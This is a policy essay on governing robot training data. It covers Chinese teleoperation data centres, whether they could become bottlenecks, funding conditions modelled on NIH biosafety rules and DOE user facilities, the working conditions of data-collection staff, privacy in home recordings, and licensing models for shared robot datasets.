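A government knows where the centres it funds are. Private ones are harder to spot because a hall of robot arms can look like any other workshop, and someone filming housework at home is almost impossible to detect. The files are even harder to track once they leave a building. In September 2026, Zhang reports, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics announced that people had downloaded its RoboMIND dataset more than 20 million times and that the total had doubled in a month. That count does not identify which robots learned from the data.

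The operator of a robot data facility can easily exclude a developer by cancelling a booking or withdrawing a pass, and a robot that is recording for one company cannot record for another. The Beijing centre could bar a developer from its robots, but it could not take back copies of the RoboMIND dataset.

Robot data have some protection against copying because a recording may suit only one kind of robot. A product manager at JD.com's cloud business told *Science and Technology Daily* (Guan and Zhang, 2026) that data from a robot 1.2 metres tall are hard to use on one 1.8 metres tall. This makes a dataset less useful to some people, whether they obtain it legitimately or not, so it reduces the value of controlling access to the data as well as the risk of copying.

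Robot data is harder to measure than computing power. An inspector can count robots and operator hours and measure floor space, but an hour of recording has no standard measure of usefulness comparable to a chip's rated speed. Potter's understanding in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) is that only a fraction of teleoperated data turns out to be useful for training. Usefulness also depends on the customer's machines, which is why the Beijing centre bought 120 robots from seven brands. An hour recorded on one brand may be useless to a customer who uses another, so a rule covering purchases above, say, 1,000 hours would treat very different purchases alike.

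Robot data has many more potential suppliers than advanced chips do. China alone has more than 70 collection centres, and a company can set up a station of its own. *The Robotics Data Gap* (Phillip An, 2026) puts the hardware cost at $50,000 to $150,000 per rig, which is a lot for a university laboratory but very little compared with the cost of making advanced chips.

A developer needs chips each time it trains a model, and more chips to run the model for customers, but it has to obtain a particular recording only once because it can reuse its copy for years. A centre that sells files therefore has most of its influence before delivery. The "training as a service" that CAICT prefers would make a centre more like a cloud computing company than a chip plant.

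A government might still be able to detect unauthorised use of its data. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, accepts that data are hard to police, but suggests combining controls on compute with tests for such use. Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a model has trained on a particular dataset. Canary tokens are markers that a producer plants in the data so that it can recognise them later. A speculative example for robots is a slight, unnecessary turn of the wrist in a few hundred recordings, which a robot trained on them might repeat. Singhal writes that even where such methods work, they give auditors evidence but do not prove that a developer complied.

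### What a developer will put up with

Shutting a developer out of a facility matters only if the developer would be worse off elsewhere. Let $V_{\text{public}}$ be the value of public access to a developer after it has paid the price, $c$ the cost of the duties that come with it, and $V_{\text{alt}}$ the value of its best alternative. The developer will accept the duties only if

$$V_{\text{public}} - c \ge V_{\text{alt}}$$

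The burden on the developer, $c$, includes paperwork, delay, extra testing and any trade secrets it has to reveal. The argument uses ordinary bargaining logic, and nobody has published an estimate of $c$ for a robot company.

In an example with invented prices, a developer needs 10,000 hours of recordings, which cost $100 an hour privately and $40 an hour from a public centre. Using the centre would save $600,000. If the recordings are equally good, the developer will accept duties that cost up to that amount and will buy privately if they cost more.

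The result depends heavily on the recordings being equally good. Suppose the private ones are worth $2 million to the developer, and the public ones are worth a quarter less because the centre uses a different robot. The developer loses $500,000 by choosing the public ones, and the largest burden it will accept falls to $100,000. If the public recordings are worth 30 percent less, it will accept no burden.

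A cheap substitute has the same effect. CAICT reported that simple recordings made without a robot sell for about 100 yuan an hour, or roughly $15. If these served the developer equally well, it could buy them for $150,000 and would refuse the public offer at $400,000, even with no duties attached. The appeal of the public offer therefore depends on how well such recordings can replace data collected with robots.

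Whether a customer would accept a duty also depends on how much data it needs. A start-up that needs only 1,000 hours saves $60,000 by using the public centre, so it would not accept a fixed duty costing $100,000, such as employing a safety officer. A company buying 10,000 hours would save enough to accept it. Duties that grew with use would be less of a burden on small firms, which are the most likely to need the centre.

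A voluntary condition could also end up covering mostly the careful developers. A company that already records every accident gives up little by agreeing to report them, but $c$ is larger for a company with something to hide, so it has more reason to go elsewhere. A regulator might still learn a good deal from the reports about how robots fail.

Restrictions can also encourage developers to create alternatives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that further controls on chips would give America's adversaries more reason to develop their own computing systems. Robot developers could likewise respond to heavy conditions on access to a facility's data by building their own collection sites, which is much easier than building a chip industry.

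### Where else developers can get data

The Beijing centre had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside partners by September 2026. A robotics professor and company founder told *Science and Technology Daily* that the whole industry produces 250,000 to 300,000 hours a month. At that rate, the industry produces as much as the centre had delivered in three or four days. The centre's share looks larger when measured by capacity, since it can record 600 hours a day, or about 18,000 a month, which would be 6 or 7 percent of the industry's output. These comparisons are rough because the professor described the underlying figures as incomplete.

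Some private collections are already far larger than anything a single public centre has delivered. The American company Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and more than half a million by April 2026, according to its *GEN-1*. Zhang cites an industry estimate that puts China's entire stock of compliant recordings of real physical interaction at about half a million hours, though the two counts may use different definitions. An reports that Scale AI, an American data company, has recorded more than 100,000 hours in its own laboratories in San Francisco.

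JD.com wants to collect 10 million hours of data in two years, or about 417,000 hours a month, which is well above the output reported for the whole industry. According to Rest of World, the company plans to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers, and it has a "data collection neighborhood" in the city of Suqian where residents film themselves doing chores. Workers at a care home and a kiwifruit farm also wear cameras. The local government is a partner in the project, so some of this supposedly private data also depends on public support, and Suqian might be able to ask for something in return.

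Most of these methods need no robot. The Standard reports that Chinese companies offer people about 20 yuan an hour to wear sensors and recording equipment while tightening screws or picking fruit. Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in Shandong, earns the same rate for filming herself doing housework six hours a day. In the United States, the start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers to record first-person video and says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

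In November 2026 Nvidia released 100,000 hours of first-person recordings with head and hand tracking and kept another 900,000 hours for itself (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). For a university that needs this kind of data, the best alternative is now free.

Researchers are also starting to use simulation for tasks that used to require real recordings. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) describes researchers using it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Docca writes for Nvidia, which develops simulation software for robots. A robot that learns to connect cables in simulation may still fail when it handles real ones.

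Robots already in use may become the largest source of robot data. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and Amazon runs its own large robot model on 500 machines, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. But many humanoids entertain visitors or greet shoppers, and the manager of the Shijingshan centre told The Standard that fewer than 5 percent of those China shipped in the first half of the year could do practical work on a production line. If 5 percent of the 38,000 could, and each produced one useful hour of data a day, they would supply about 57,000 hours a month, around three times the full capacity of the Beijing centre.

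These logs also contain examples of robots failing at real sites and people stepping in, which staged recordings often lack. Figure, 1X and other robot makers are trying to collect such examples, according to Sacra's *Generalist's Deployment Data Flywheel*. The robot-software company Skild is instead partnering with ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and MiR, which already have industrial machines in the field, according to Sacra's *Race to Supply Robot Brains*. Such logs will also show accidents that a government can see only if it asks for the logs.

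### Will data centres for robots become bottlenecks?

An makes the strongest case that dedicated collection facilities will become bottlenecks for embodied AI, as TSMC's plants did for chips, and that whoever runs them will have comparable leverage. He reasons that data accumulate slowly because a worker produces fewer than 200 demonstrations a day, so a country that builds facilities early can collect recordings that latecomers will find hard to match.

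An argues that neither synthetic data nor phone video gets around the bottleneck. Synthetic data can turn one recorded movement into millions of variants, but the original has to come from the real world because nobody can simulate unmeasured friction or sensor noise. Phone video lacks the force readings that distinguish a firm grip from a slip. An accepts that it may be enough for tasks that need little precision, but he thinks housework, elder care and assembly need the full set of sensors.

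An is the chief executive of Allston Labs, which specialises in data infrastructure for AI and robotics. He wants the American government to fund teleoperation facilities and match the investment of companies that build them, which could benefit his business. That is a reason to check his argument against other evidence, some of which supports him.

Data is hard to transfer between robot bodies, which is why centres buy so many models. A researcher at the automation company Shanghai STEP told *Science and Technology Daily* that video can teach a robot to dance but not to drive a screw. People tilt the screwdriver and adjust their force when the screw is slightly off the hole, and he thinks a robot needs a lot of teleoperated data to learn to do the same. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told *Rest of World* that it was "very unproven" whether teleoperation and first-person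 video could produce robots that work in any environment.

Generalist's results are the main evidence against robot data as a point of control. Its GEN-1 model learned first from data collected by people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data. The company then adapted it to each task with about one hour of robot data. On a set of tasks that included folding boxes and packing phones, GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for the previous model and 19 percent for models without the earlier training. It also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. Generalist says GEN-1 did not reach these rates on some of the tasks it tried.

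The company has since further reduced the amount of robot data needed for new tasks. In August 2026 its GEN-1.5 model succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten simple new tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Five minutes of data raised the success rate to 83 percent, according to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*.

Other developers have also had success with human video. Open-HumanWAM, a research project that published its methods and data, trained a model on 50,000 hours of human video and then adapted it with robot data. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) gives a success rate on a simulated benchmark of 92 percent when the test scenes were as tidy as the training scenes, and 69 percent when the test scenes varied. Better data could narrow this gap, though it would not necessarily have to come from a teleoperation centre.

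Even if An is right that robots need some real robot data, that need does not by itself make the data a bottleneck. TSMC has leverage because its customers need a large, continuing supply of chips that hardly any other company can make. A developer that needs only one hour of data per task can record it on a single rig. An's own examples also suggest that several companies can collect training data. Besides Scale AI, he mentions Micro1, which has contracted thousands of people in more than 50 countries to film chores, and DoorDash, which pays its couriers to record training data.

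His choice between phone video and a fully equipped facility also leaves out many of the options in between. Generalist's wearable devices record physical interaction in far more detail than a phone, and data vendors in Guangdong give factory workers wrist sensors as well as cameras. Potter and Generalist both point out that teleoperation is weak at delicate work because operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching. A person tightening a screw with their own sensor-covered hand can feel it slip, so the cheaper wearable recordings may be better for some contact-heavy tasks.

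The bottleneck could still appear for specialised data. A developer may need recordings of heavy lifting, high-voltage connectors or an unusual robot, and only one centre may have the right equipment. That centre would have real influence over those developers for as long as nobody else offered the same recordings.

### Which developers depend most on public supply

Large companies can leave public centres most easily. Generalist raised $400 million in June 2026, according to tbreak, and could buy thousands of rigs. JD.com has its own workforce to film, and Amazon has its own robots. These companies may still use public centres when they are cheap or convenient, and more than 70 percent of the Beijing centre's capacity serves industrial clients, including leading companies. But a client that can easily leave will not accept many duties.

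Small firms depend more on public supply, though Nvidia's release has narrowed the gap. They can now start from free human recordings and openly available robot models, but they may lack access to several kinds of robot, trained operators and a realistic place to check the result. A public centre would be much harder to replace for a firm that wants its software to run on seven brands of robot than for a firm with one product and one type of robot, which might buy its own rig.

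Universities are in a similar position, since few could afford a large collection site. They can do a good deal of basic research with free datasets, but experiments on touch or new robot bodies still require machines.

Makers of robots for contact-heavy work probably need data from public facilities most. Free video is of little use to a company that must know how hard its robot should hold an elderly person's arm, and few public datasets include touch. The people near these robots could also be harmed most if something went wrong. A city that funded stations for recording patient lifts would deal with only a few developers, but it could set demanding conditions for them as long as they had nowhere else to practise.

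## Conditions on funding and on the use of a facility

A city that pays for a patient-lifting station can set safety rules there without a new law by writing them into contracts it has to sign anyway. Suppose Beijing's Shijingshan district, which built the second phase of its data centre with the robot maker Leju, made its next payment depend on two duties. Every station would need an emergency stop within the operator's reach, and Leju would have to tell the district about any injury within a day. The district would also require Leju to include both duties in its contract with each developer that rents a station.

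A developer has to sign Leju's contract to use the facility. An inspector from the district then visits the stations and compares the injury reports with the robots' logs. If a developer has hidden an injury, Leju cancels its bookings. If Leju ignores the breach, the district withholds Leju's funding.

The district's means of enforcement depend on the type of contract. With a grant, it can stop remaining instalments. With a lease, it can threaten eviction, which is slow and too drastic for a small breach. With a purchase contract, it can refuse robots or recordings that do not meet the terms, and Chinese state bodies buy enough humanoids for a refusal to matter. A user agreement works fastest, since the operator, Leju, can withdraw a developer's pass the same day. But that agreement is between Leju and the developer, and Leju loses a customer whenever it enforces the rule. The district would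 be safer if its own contract with Leju let it close a station.

Duties on the operator, Leju, are the easiest to enforce, because it signs the district's contract and its robots and staff are on the premises. A duty on a visiting developer, such as declaring the hazards of a test, normally ends with the visit. A funder can also try to bind a whole company, including its private laboratory and the robots it has already sold. That would cover far more of the places where a robot could hurt someone, but inspectors could enter them only if the contract allowed it, and the company would give up much more by signing.

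### The American rules on recombinant DNA

Biologists have the longest experience with a funding condition that covers a whole organisation. In 1976, soon after scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for such experiments. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and it makes compliance a condition of its grants.

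NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a chapter of its grants policy, sets out the current terms. If an organisation receives NIH support for this kind of research, the guidelines apply to all such research there, including projects that NIH does not fund. A university with one NIH grant for work on modified viruses must also follow them when a drug company pays for similar work in another of its laboratories. A robotics funder that copied this rule could require Leju to report injuries at its private sites too.

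NIH leaves most of the checking to the organisations themselves. Each must have a biosafety committee to review whether an experiment's procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. Since June 2025, each has also had to post the committee's minutes on a public website. Local reviewers know the building and the people, but they are colleagues of the scientists they review. A draft NIH policy would require at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community, and would bar members from approving projects in which they have a stake. A committee for a patient-lifting station could include a nurse and a relative of someone in care.

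Organisations must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. They must report some accidents immediately, depending on the laboratory's biosafety level, which runs from 1 for the least dangerous work to 4 for the most. Immediate reporting covers clear exposures at level 2, and both clear and possible exposures at levels 3 and 4, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the current rules with its draft.

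If an organisation breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its grants for this research, or require it to get approval for every such project in advance. NIH's *Remedies for Noncompliance or Enforcement Actions* describes milder steps that apply to grants in general. NIH can first add special conditions. If those fail, it can withhold payments until the recipient corrects the problem, or refuse to cover the costs of the activity concerned. These steps make the threat of enforcement more believable, because a funder will hesitate to close a whole research programme over a late report.

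NIH has used such steps against Duke University, though not over biosafety. It placed extra restrictions on the university's grants after several cases of research misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH put additional restrictions on Duke grants after multiple misconduct cases*. A specialist interviewed for the article said that not every institution has the money and staff to prevent and handle such cases. A small robot company would likewise struggle to meet a long list of duties.

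It is hard to tell how well laboratories comply. Outsiders can get incident reports through freedom-of-information requests, but organisations may write them in any format, and unreported accidents are missing. NIH wants to make a standard template compulsory to improve the reports' consistency and quality, which suggests that they currently vary a good deal. It also asked the public how effective its compliance and enforcement mechanisms are. After 50 years, the guidelines are good evidence that a funder can get universities to set up committees and accept reporting duties, but weaker evidence that doing so makes accidents rarer.

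### What NIH wants to change

NIH published a draft replacement for its current guidelines in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets the start date at six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the current guidelines will stay in force until at least spring 2027.

The draft would extend the rules from genetic engineering to laboratory research with most biohazards, including natural germs and toxins. An institution that received any NIH funding would have to follow them, even if the money were for something else. Before covered research could take place, a senior official would have to sign an assurance that the institution would comply, and NIH would have to approve the assurance, for up to four years. The draft is lighter in other respects, since a single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments and the policy would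 not cover genetically modified plants.

An institution would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. It would handle lesser incidents itself, such as most animal bites in lower-risk laboratories. But it would have to post both kinds of report online, after removing whatever the rules allow it to withhold.

NIH also proposes a confidential channel for near misses and procedural problems. Institutions could voluntarily send reports to a separate data centre, which would remove identifying details and study the patterns. NIH could not use the reports to punish anyone unless the incident had infected a worker or released something into the environment. A robot centre could similarly accept voluntary, confidential reports when a robot drops a dummy, while still requiring a prompt, public report if a robot drops a person.

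Neither version applies to private laboratories that take no NIH money. NIH "encouraged" them to follow the draft and asked for ideas on how to persuade them, and a funder can do little more than that. The gap would probably be wider in robotics, where the largest developers have private money and their own data. Other laws may still apply to these developers, just as American rules on the most dangerous germs and toxins apply to laboratories regardless of who funds them.

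Conditions of this kind can change quickly. In June 2025 NIH announced, with immediate effect, that it would end or suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a germ more harmful or easier to spread. The University of Maine's *Research Compliance* (2025) page notes that NIH did this to carry out an executive order. A government could act just as quickly after a serious robot accident. It could also drop a safety condition that quickly, so a developer might put off expensive changes in the hope that the next administration would not require them.

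### Safety review before an experiment

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs laboratories, called user facilities, that resemble a robot data centre more closely because outsiders come to use expensive equipment for a limited time. They include X-ray sources, microscopes and supercomputers, and the DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they are open to researchers of any nationality or institution. Independent reviewers judge each proposal's scientific merit, and the facility judges whether the work is feasible and safe.

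At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, users submit a safety form at least 14 days before an on-site experiment, listing who will take part, what they will do and what the hazards are. Safety staff and the people who run the instrument review the form and ask for changes if necessary. Every team member must complete the required training.

When the team arrives, its spokesperson signs a statement that the form is accurate. A floor coordinator checks the hazards and training against a control plan and posts the documents beside the instrument. According to the Advanced Photon Source's *Experiment Safety Overview*, the experiment cannot begin until the documents are posted, and it officially ends when the coordinator takes them down. *Safety at the ALS*, from the Advanced Light Source, a similar facility in California, requires a form for every experiment, including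 remote ones.

This procedure would transfer easily to robots. A developer who wanted to test patient lifting with a dummy could declare the robot's model, its top speed, the weight it would lift and whether anyone would stand within reach of its arms. The floor coordinator would test the emergency stop before posting the form. Replacing the dummy with a volunteer would require a new form. The Advanced Photon Source has a comparable rule. Outside groups that operate their own instruments there must run a safety review programme and get written approval before making a change that could significantly raise the risk to people, the environment or the facility.

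The contracts also show how duties can pass down to individuals. At Berkeley Lab, the user's home institution must sign an agreement on liability and intellectual property before work starts. An archived page of *Sample Agreements* describes a master contract with two appendices, one that sets out the project and one that informs the researcher of the safety duties the institution has accepted. SLAC's *User Agreement General Comments FAQ* (2023), from another national laboratory in California, says that users may not modify the department's template. A common template would be useful in China, because without one a developer could press a city to drop a duty by threatening to move to another.

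### A lower price for publishing safety results

DOE facilities generally give free time to users who intend to publish their results, but charge the full cost to those who want to keep them private. NSLS-II, an X-ray source on Long Island, charges the latter group $790 an hour in fiscal year 2026 and rounds partial hours up. A 48-hour experiment would cost a company $37,920 if it kept the results private.

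In exchange, the paying user can keep most of the technical data and the rights to any inventions, according to DOE. The user may still have to disclose some information. The *Proprietary User Agreement* of NERSC, a DOE supercomputing centre, makes the title and scope of the work public and requires the user and the laboratory to agree on a "meaningful list" of results and data to release.

A robot data centre could offer a discount to developers that publish safety results. At CAICT's estimate of 275 yuan an hour, a developer that used 2,000 hours would pay 550,000 yuan at full cost. Halving the price would save it 275,000 yuan. A developer that would otherwise pay full price should accept the discount if the paperwork and lost secrecy cost it less than that.

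The contract would have to specify what the developer must publish. The DOE rule covers scientific results in general, and a robot company could satisfy a similar rule with a paper about its successes. A more useful rule would require the developer to report the number of attempts, every drop and collision, the highest force on a person or dummy, and each time an operator had to take over. The developer could keep its model and training methods secret. The centre could pay the discount as a refund, only after the results were published and it had checked them against its own logs.

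Companies with poor results would be the most willing to pay full price to avoid disclosing them. The safety review and the duty to report injuries should therefore apply at both prices, and the only extra condition of the discount should be disclosing the additional results.

The discount needs funding. The federal budget pays for the DOE's free hours, while a centre like Liuzhou's already runs on subsidies. Some local governments in China already give vouchers to robotics firms, and a city could make these larger for firms that publish. This would attach the condition to money the city already planned to spend.

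### The people who operate the robots

A data centre has its most direct control over the working conditions of its own operators. It decides how long they wear a headset and how close they stand to a robot, so a funder could set conditions on both without waiting for a visiting developer to agree.

At a research institute in Jiaxing, Zhejiang, nearly 300 people record data, most of them born after 2000. Many come from vocational schools, some as interns. *【活力中国调研行】00后“数采员”* (宁, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) describes operators watching the task from behind the robot, far enough away to leave its limbs free. One operator was afraid at first that a large movement would damage the machine. The distance also protects the operator, and a funder could make it a rule by requiring a marked line on the floor and a stop button on the operator's side.

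The workers interviewed by the Chinese business site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) complained mostly of strain. Its *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026) describes a 22-year-old in Shanxi province who worked eight-hour shifts, six days a week, for 120 yuan a day or 135 yuan a night. He carried a battery pack and held a gripper in each hand, and his neck, shoulders and wrists ached by the end of the day. He left after a month. A team leader in Jiangsu said some people could wear a headset for only an hour and several had quit because of dizziness.

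A company in Beijing gives its operators 15 minutes' rest after every 45 minutes of work. At a company in Guangzhou, workers rested every two hours, when the equipment ran out of power, until the company supplied external batteries that let them work for more than four hours without stopping. A funder could require the Beijing schedule everywhere and easily check compliance, since the recordings carry timestamps.

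How a company counts work can also discourage breaks. In 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* (2026), a reporter took a trial shift in a rented flat in Beijing, where day workers earned 200 yuan and got a 50-yuan bonus for five hours of usable recordings. Taking off the equipment, going to the toilet and setting everything up again took him and his partner almost half an hour. Faulty equipment used up nearly half the shift. A city that paid its centre only by the usable hour would add to the pressure to skip breaks, so it might do better to pay partly for staffed hours.

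*Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) finds that many companies hire through outsourcing. One recruiting company said it paid a labour agency 300 yuan a day for each worker, who received 200. Few of the jobs came with social insurance. A duty that covered only workers on the centre's own payroll would therefore miss many of the people doing the work, so the contract would have to require the same terms from agencies.

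Most of the harshest accounts concern private data companies, some of which use no robots. Conditions in publicly backed centres may be better. Trainers at the Wuhan centre work eight-hour shifts, according to Emirates247. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a student at another centre who told reporters the job was "a fine gig, though it's a bit boring". But journalists usually see public centres on arranged visits. Night work may become more common. The head of a company planning a centre in Fujian told China Daily (2026) that each robot there would work 24 hours a day, with people guiding it remotely.

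Chinese law already deals with much of this. The Labour Law normally limits work to eight hours a day and an average of 44 hours a week, and requires at least one day off a week. The Shanxi schedule comes to 48 hours a week if the whole shift counts as work, so part of it should earn overtime pay. The Labour Contract Law generally limits part-time work for one employer to four hours a day and 24 a week, regardless of how the job is advertised. Employers must also enrol employees in social insurance, which covers injuries at work. National rules on vocational-school internships generally forbid overtime and night shifts.

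These protections depend largely on whether a worker counts as an employee, and someone hired through an agency or by the day may have to prove that they are one. A funding condition would help because the city could ask for contracts and insurance records and check them before each payment. The city could also require accident cover for everyone on the floor, regardless of their legal status.

An, the data-company founder who wants public money for American teleoperation centres, also proposes labour standards for the people who work in them. He wants an official occupation of "data demonstration worker" and a rule requiring each company to tell workers how it will use their recordings and what it expects the recordings to be worth. He also wants development banks to make loans to the robotics industry conditional on minimum labour standards. His reasons are partly practical, since he expects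 better-trained workers to produce better data. The Beijing operator's experience gives that some support, because the robot trained on her recordings learned her habit of closing the gripper on nothing.

### Recording homes and faces

A real kitchen shows far more about someone's private life than a staged one. Daniel Wang paid 149 yuan for a robot from the company X Square Robot to spend three hours tidying his Beijing flat alongside a human housekeeper. The housekeeper did most of the chores, and Rest of World reports that the robot's main task was to collect training data. Wang said he did not mind showing his home, but his consent does not mean that the housekeeper, or a guest who came to the door, also agreed.

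Recording at home raises the same problem even when no robot is involved. Hu describes a mother of two who films herself picking up building blocks and toy cars while her children sleep. Stay-at-home mothers make up nearly 60 percent of her employer's team of about 100. In Suqian, where care workers wear head cameras, some of the people in view may be too ill to understand what they are agreeing to.

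China's Personal Information Protection Law requires consent to collect personal data unless another legal ground applies. When consent is the ground, sensitive data such as biometric information requires separate consent. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian has to agree. The Civil Code also forbids filming inside someone's home without clear permission. People can withdraw their consent, but this does little to protect them once a centre has sold copies of their data to several companies.

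The best time to protect the people in a recording is therefore before it is delivered. A funder could require a signed form from every adult in the household and make the centre blur faces, photographs and documents before a recording leaves its servers. Companies already do some of this for their own reasons. In the Beijing flat, a recording that showed a face was worthless, and the workers had to mark it as invalid. An inspector could check a random sample for faces and withhold payment if too many turned up.

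Conditions on the use of a facility do not cover recordings made in people's homes. But a city that buys such recordings, or helps to organise their collection as Suqian does, can put the same conditions in the purchase contract.

### Do conditions drive users away?

The DOE facilities show that a strict safety review is compatible with heavy demand. The Energy Sciences Coalition's *FY 2026 Office of Science Conference Statement* (2025) says that more than 38,000 researchers rely on them. The coalition lobbies for the facilities' budget and has reason to stress their popularity, but it complains that they have too little money to run fully, and it expects that thousands more people would use them if they were fully funded.

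Few of those users may be companies, however. EMSL's *User and Proposal Statistics* (2026), from a DOE laboratory for molecular and environmental science, counted 599 users in the 2025 fiscal year, 13 of them from industry. The year before, 14 of 720 users came from industry. At Berkeley Lab's Molecular Foundry, which studies materials at the nanoscale, nearly all projects are non-proprietary. Companies may dislike the publication rule or the price of avoiding it, or they may have little use for this kind of science. EMSL's count is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The reason would matter more for a robot centre, since most of its customers are companies.

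By definition, a DOE user facility does not compete with an available private service, so a scientist who dislikes the safety form may have no alternative. Universities depend on NIH in a similar way. A robot developer usually has other sources of recordings, so burdensome conditions are more likely to drive it away from a public facility.

Even so, most of the duties that apply inside the building should not deter developers. A developer loses little when the centre gives operators regular breaks or blurs faces, though the centre may charge slightly more. A safety form requires some staff time and up to two weeks' notice, which would annoy a team that changes its robot every few days. The centre could approve a range of speeds and weights in advance and ask for a new form only for tests outside those ranges. The Advanced Photon Source already lets a team reuse an unchanged form for up to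 a year.

Companies are much more at risk of refusing a facility's terms if the duties apply to the whole company rather than only to its visit. A university accepts the NIH rules across its campus because NIH money supports a large part of its research, while a robot company may want only a few weeks at a testing station. No robot data centre has tried to impose a company-wide duty, so nobody knows how many companies would refuse. A city could find out by offering two contracts for the same station. One would cover only the visit, and the other would be cheaper but would also require the company to report injuries everywhere it operates.

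## Terms of access to shared robot data

Suppose a city pays a centre to record 1,000 patient lifts and wants other developers to learn from them. The centre's rules on emergency stops and injury reports apply only on its premises, so they don't cover a file on another company's server. Once the recordings leave the centre, the city's influence depends on how it released them.

A facility can share robot data in four main ways. With an open download, anyone can copy the data and do almost anything with it. A licence with use limits also lets anyone copy the data, but forbids some uses, such as commercial ones. Under controlled access, a reviewer approves each applicant's purpose, and the applicant signs an agreement before receiving a copy. On a secure platform, approved users work on the facility's computers and take away only their results. The table shows how much control each option gives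 the facility when it works as intended.

| Form of release | What the holder can see | What it can forbid | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | A download count | Very little | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Licence with use limits | A download count, and any misuse that comes to light | Named uses, if it is willing to sue | A violator's right to use the data, but not the copy |
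| Controlled access | Who has the data, and for what stated purpose | Any use outside the approved project | Permission and future deliveries; deletion depends on the user |
| Secure platform | Who used which data, and when | Downloads as well as uses, if the software can block them | Access to the data, but not results that have already left |

### RoboMIND as an open release

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics has released two versions of the RoboMIND dataset. The first, described in *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024), has 107,000 demonstrations of 479 tasks on four kinds of robot, along with 5,000 recorded failures. The second, from December 2025, has more than 1,000 hours of data from six kinds of two-arm robot, which handled 1,139 objects in settings such as kitchens, supermarkets and assembly lines. Hou and colleagues also released 20,000 simulated recordings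 and digital copies of the robots and scenes, so that other teams can repeat the tasks in simulation.

The first version of RoboMIND carries the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Voxel51's *RoboMIND → FiftyOne (Native Multimodal MCAP)*. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material. Users must keep the legal notices and state their changes, as Voxel51 did when it converted its 32-episode sample to another file format. The permission is irrevocable for anyone who follows these terms. The Beijing centre could require users of a new version to report injuries, but developers could keep using the old version under its original terms.

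The reported 20 million downloads make a recall hopeless, though the number of users may be much smaller. Newsgd earlier reported 6 million downloads. Humanoid Guide's *RoboMIND humanoid dataset surpasses 20 million downloads* notes that the centre's later figure comes with no independent audit and no count of unique users. If each of the second version's 310,000 recordings counted as a separate download, 65 complete copies would account for the total. Even 65 copies would be too many to recall if their owners could legally pass them on.

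The centre has kept more control over the data it delivers directly to partners, which total about 30 times as many hours as RoboMIND 2.0. It could still write safety conditions into future supply contracts.

### What a stricter licence adds

Other robot datasets have stricter licences. Part of RH20T, a dataset of contact-heavy tasks, is free only for non-commercial use. AgiBot chose similar terms for the dataset described in Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot World 2026 Dataset Targets Real-World Humanoid Training*, and also requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence.

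A city could write a safety condition in the same style, for example by letting companies use its patient-lift recordings only if they report injuries caused by the robots they train. But the city would not know who had downloaded the recordings, so it would have to discover a violation by chance and then prove it. The law is also uncertain. Public licences generally rely on copyright or related rights, which may not cover raw joint positions and forces. Courts have also not settled whether a trained model counts as an adapted version of its training data. A signed contract avoids much of this uncertainty because both sides can agree on what it covers, including the model.

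### China's data communities and data spaces

Chinese officials have encouraged robot companies to pool data for several years. In 2024 a state-backed innovation centre in Shanghai began a data-sharing initiative for humanoid makers (Oitzman, 2024, *China launches data-sharing initiative for humanoid developers*). In 2026 the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source projects, started a dataset community under the industry ministry's guidance. Leju leads the community, and its partners include the robot maker Unitree and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

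Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* (2026) lists the community's aims as connecting isolated datasets, cutting collection costs, speeding up labelling and helping models cope with new situations. The list includes no safety duties. The community could still agree on common rules more easily than dozens of separate centres could, if it did so before releasing the data. But its members are competitors who joined to get more data, so they might resist a rule that added work to sharing.

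Trusted data spaces are a more cautious approach. The owner keeps the recordings and lets others request them under terms that software can read and apply. China's National Data Administration plans to develop such systems by 2028, and Wei Sha and colleagues at CAICT and Tianjin University have designed one for factory robots.

In one example, a car-parts plant wants an outside software company to improve its bolt-tightening robots. The plant first removes order numbers and vehicle numbers from the recordings, then lists the edited recordings in a shared catalogue. When the software company requests data, a program called a connector checks the company's identity, selects the recordings and fields that the contract allows, and logs the transfer. The company trains a model and sends it back. The plant tests the model in isolation, introduces it gradually and keeps the old version ready in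 case of problems.

The contract could also forbid the company to reuse the trained model for another customer, or require it to keep a record of each version. Wei and colleagues want these terms mainly to protect trade secrets, since a model trained on thousands of bolt-tightening operations could reveal the plant's settings. A funder could use the same contract to require injury reports from every site where the model runs.

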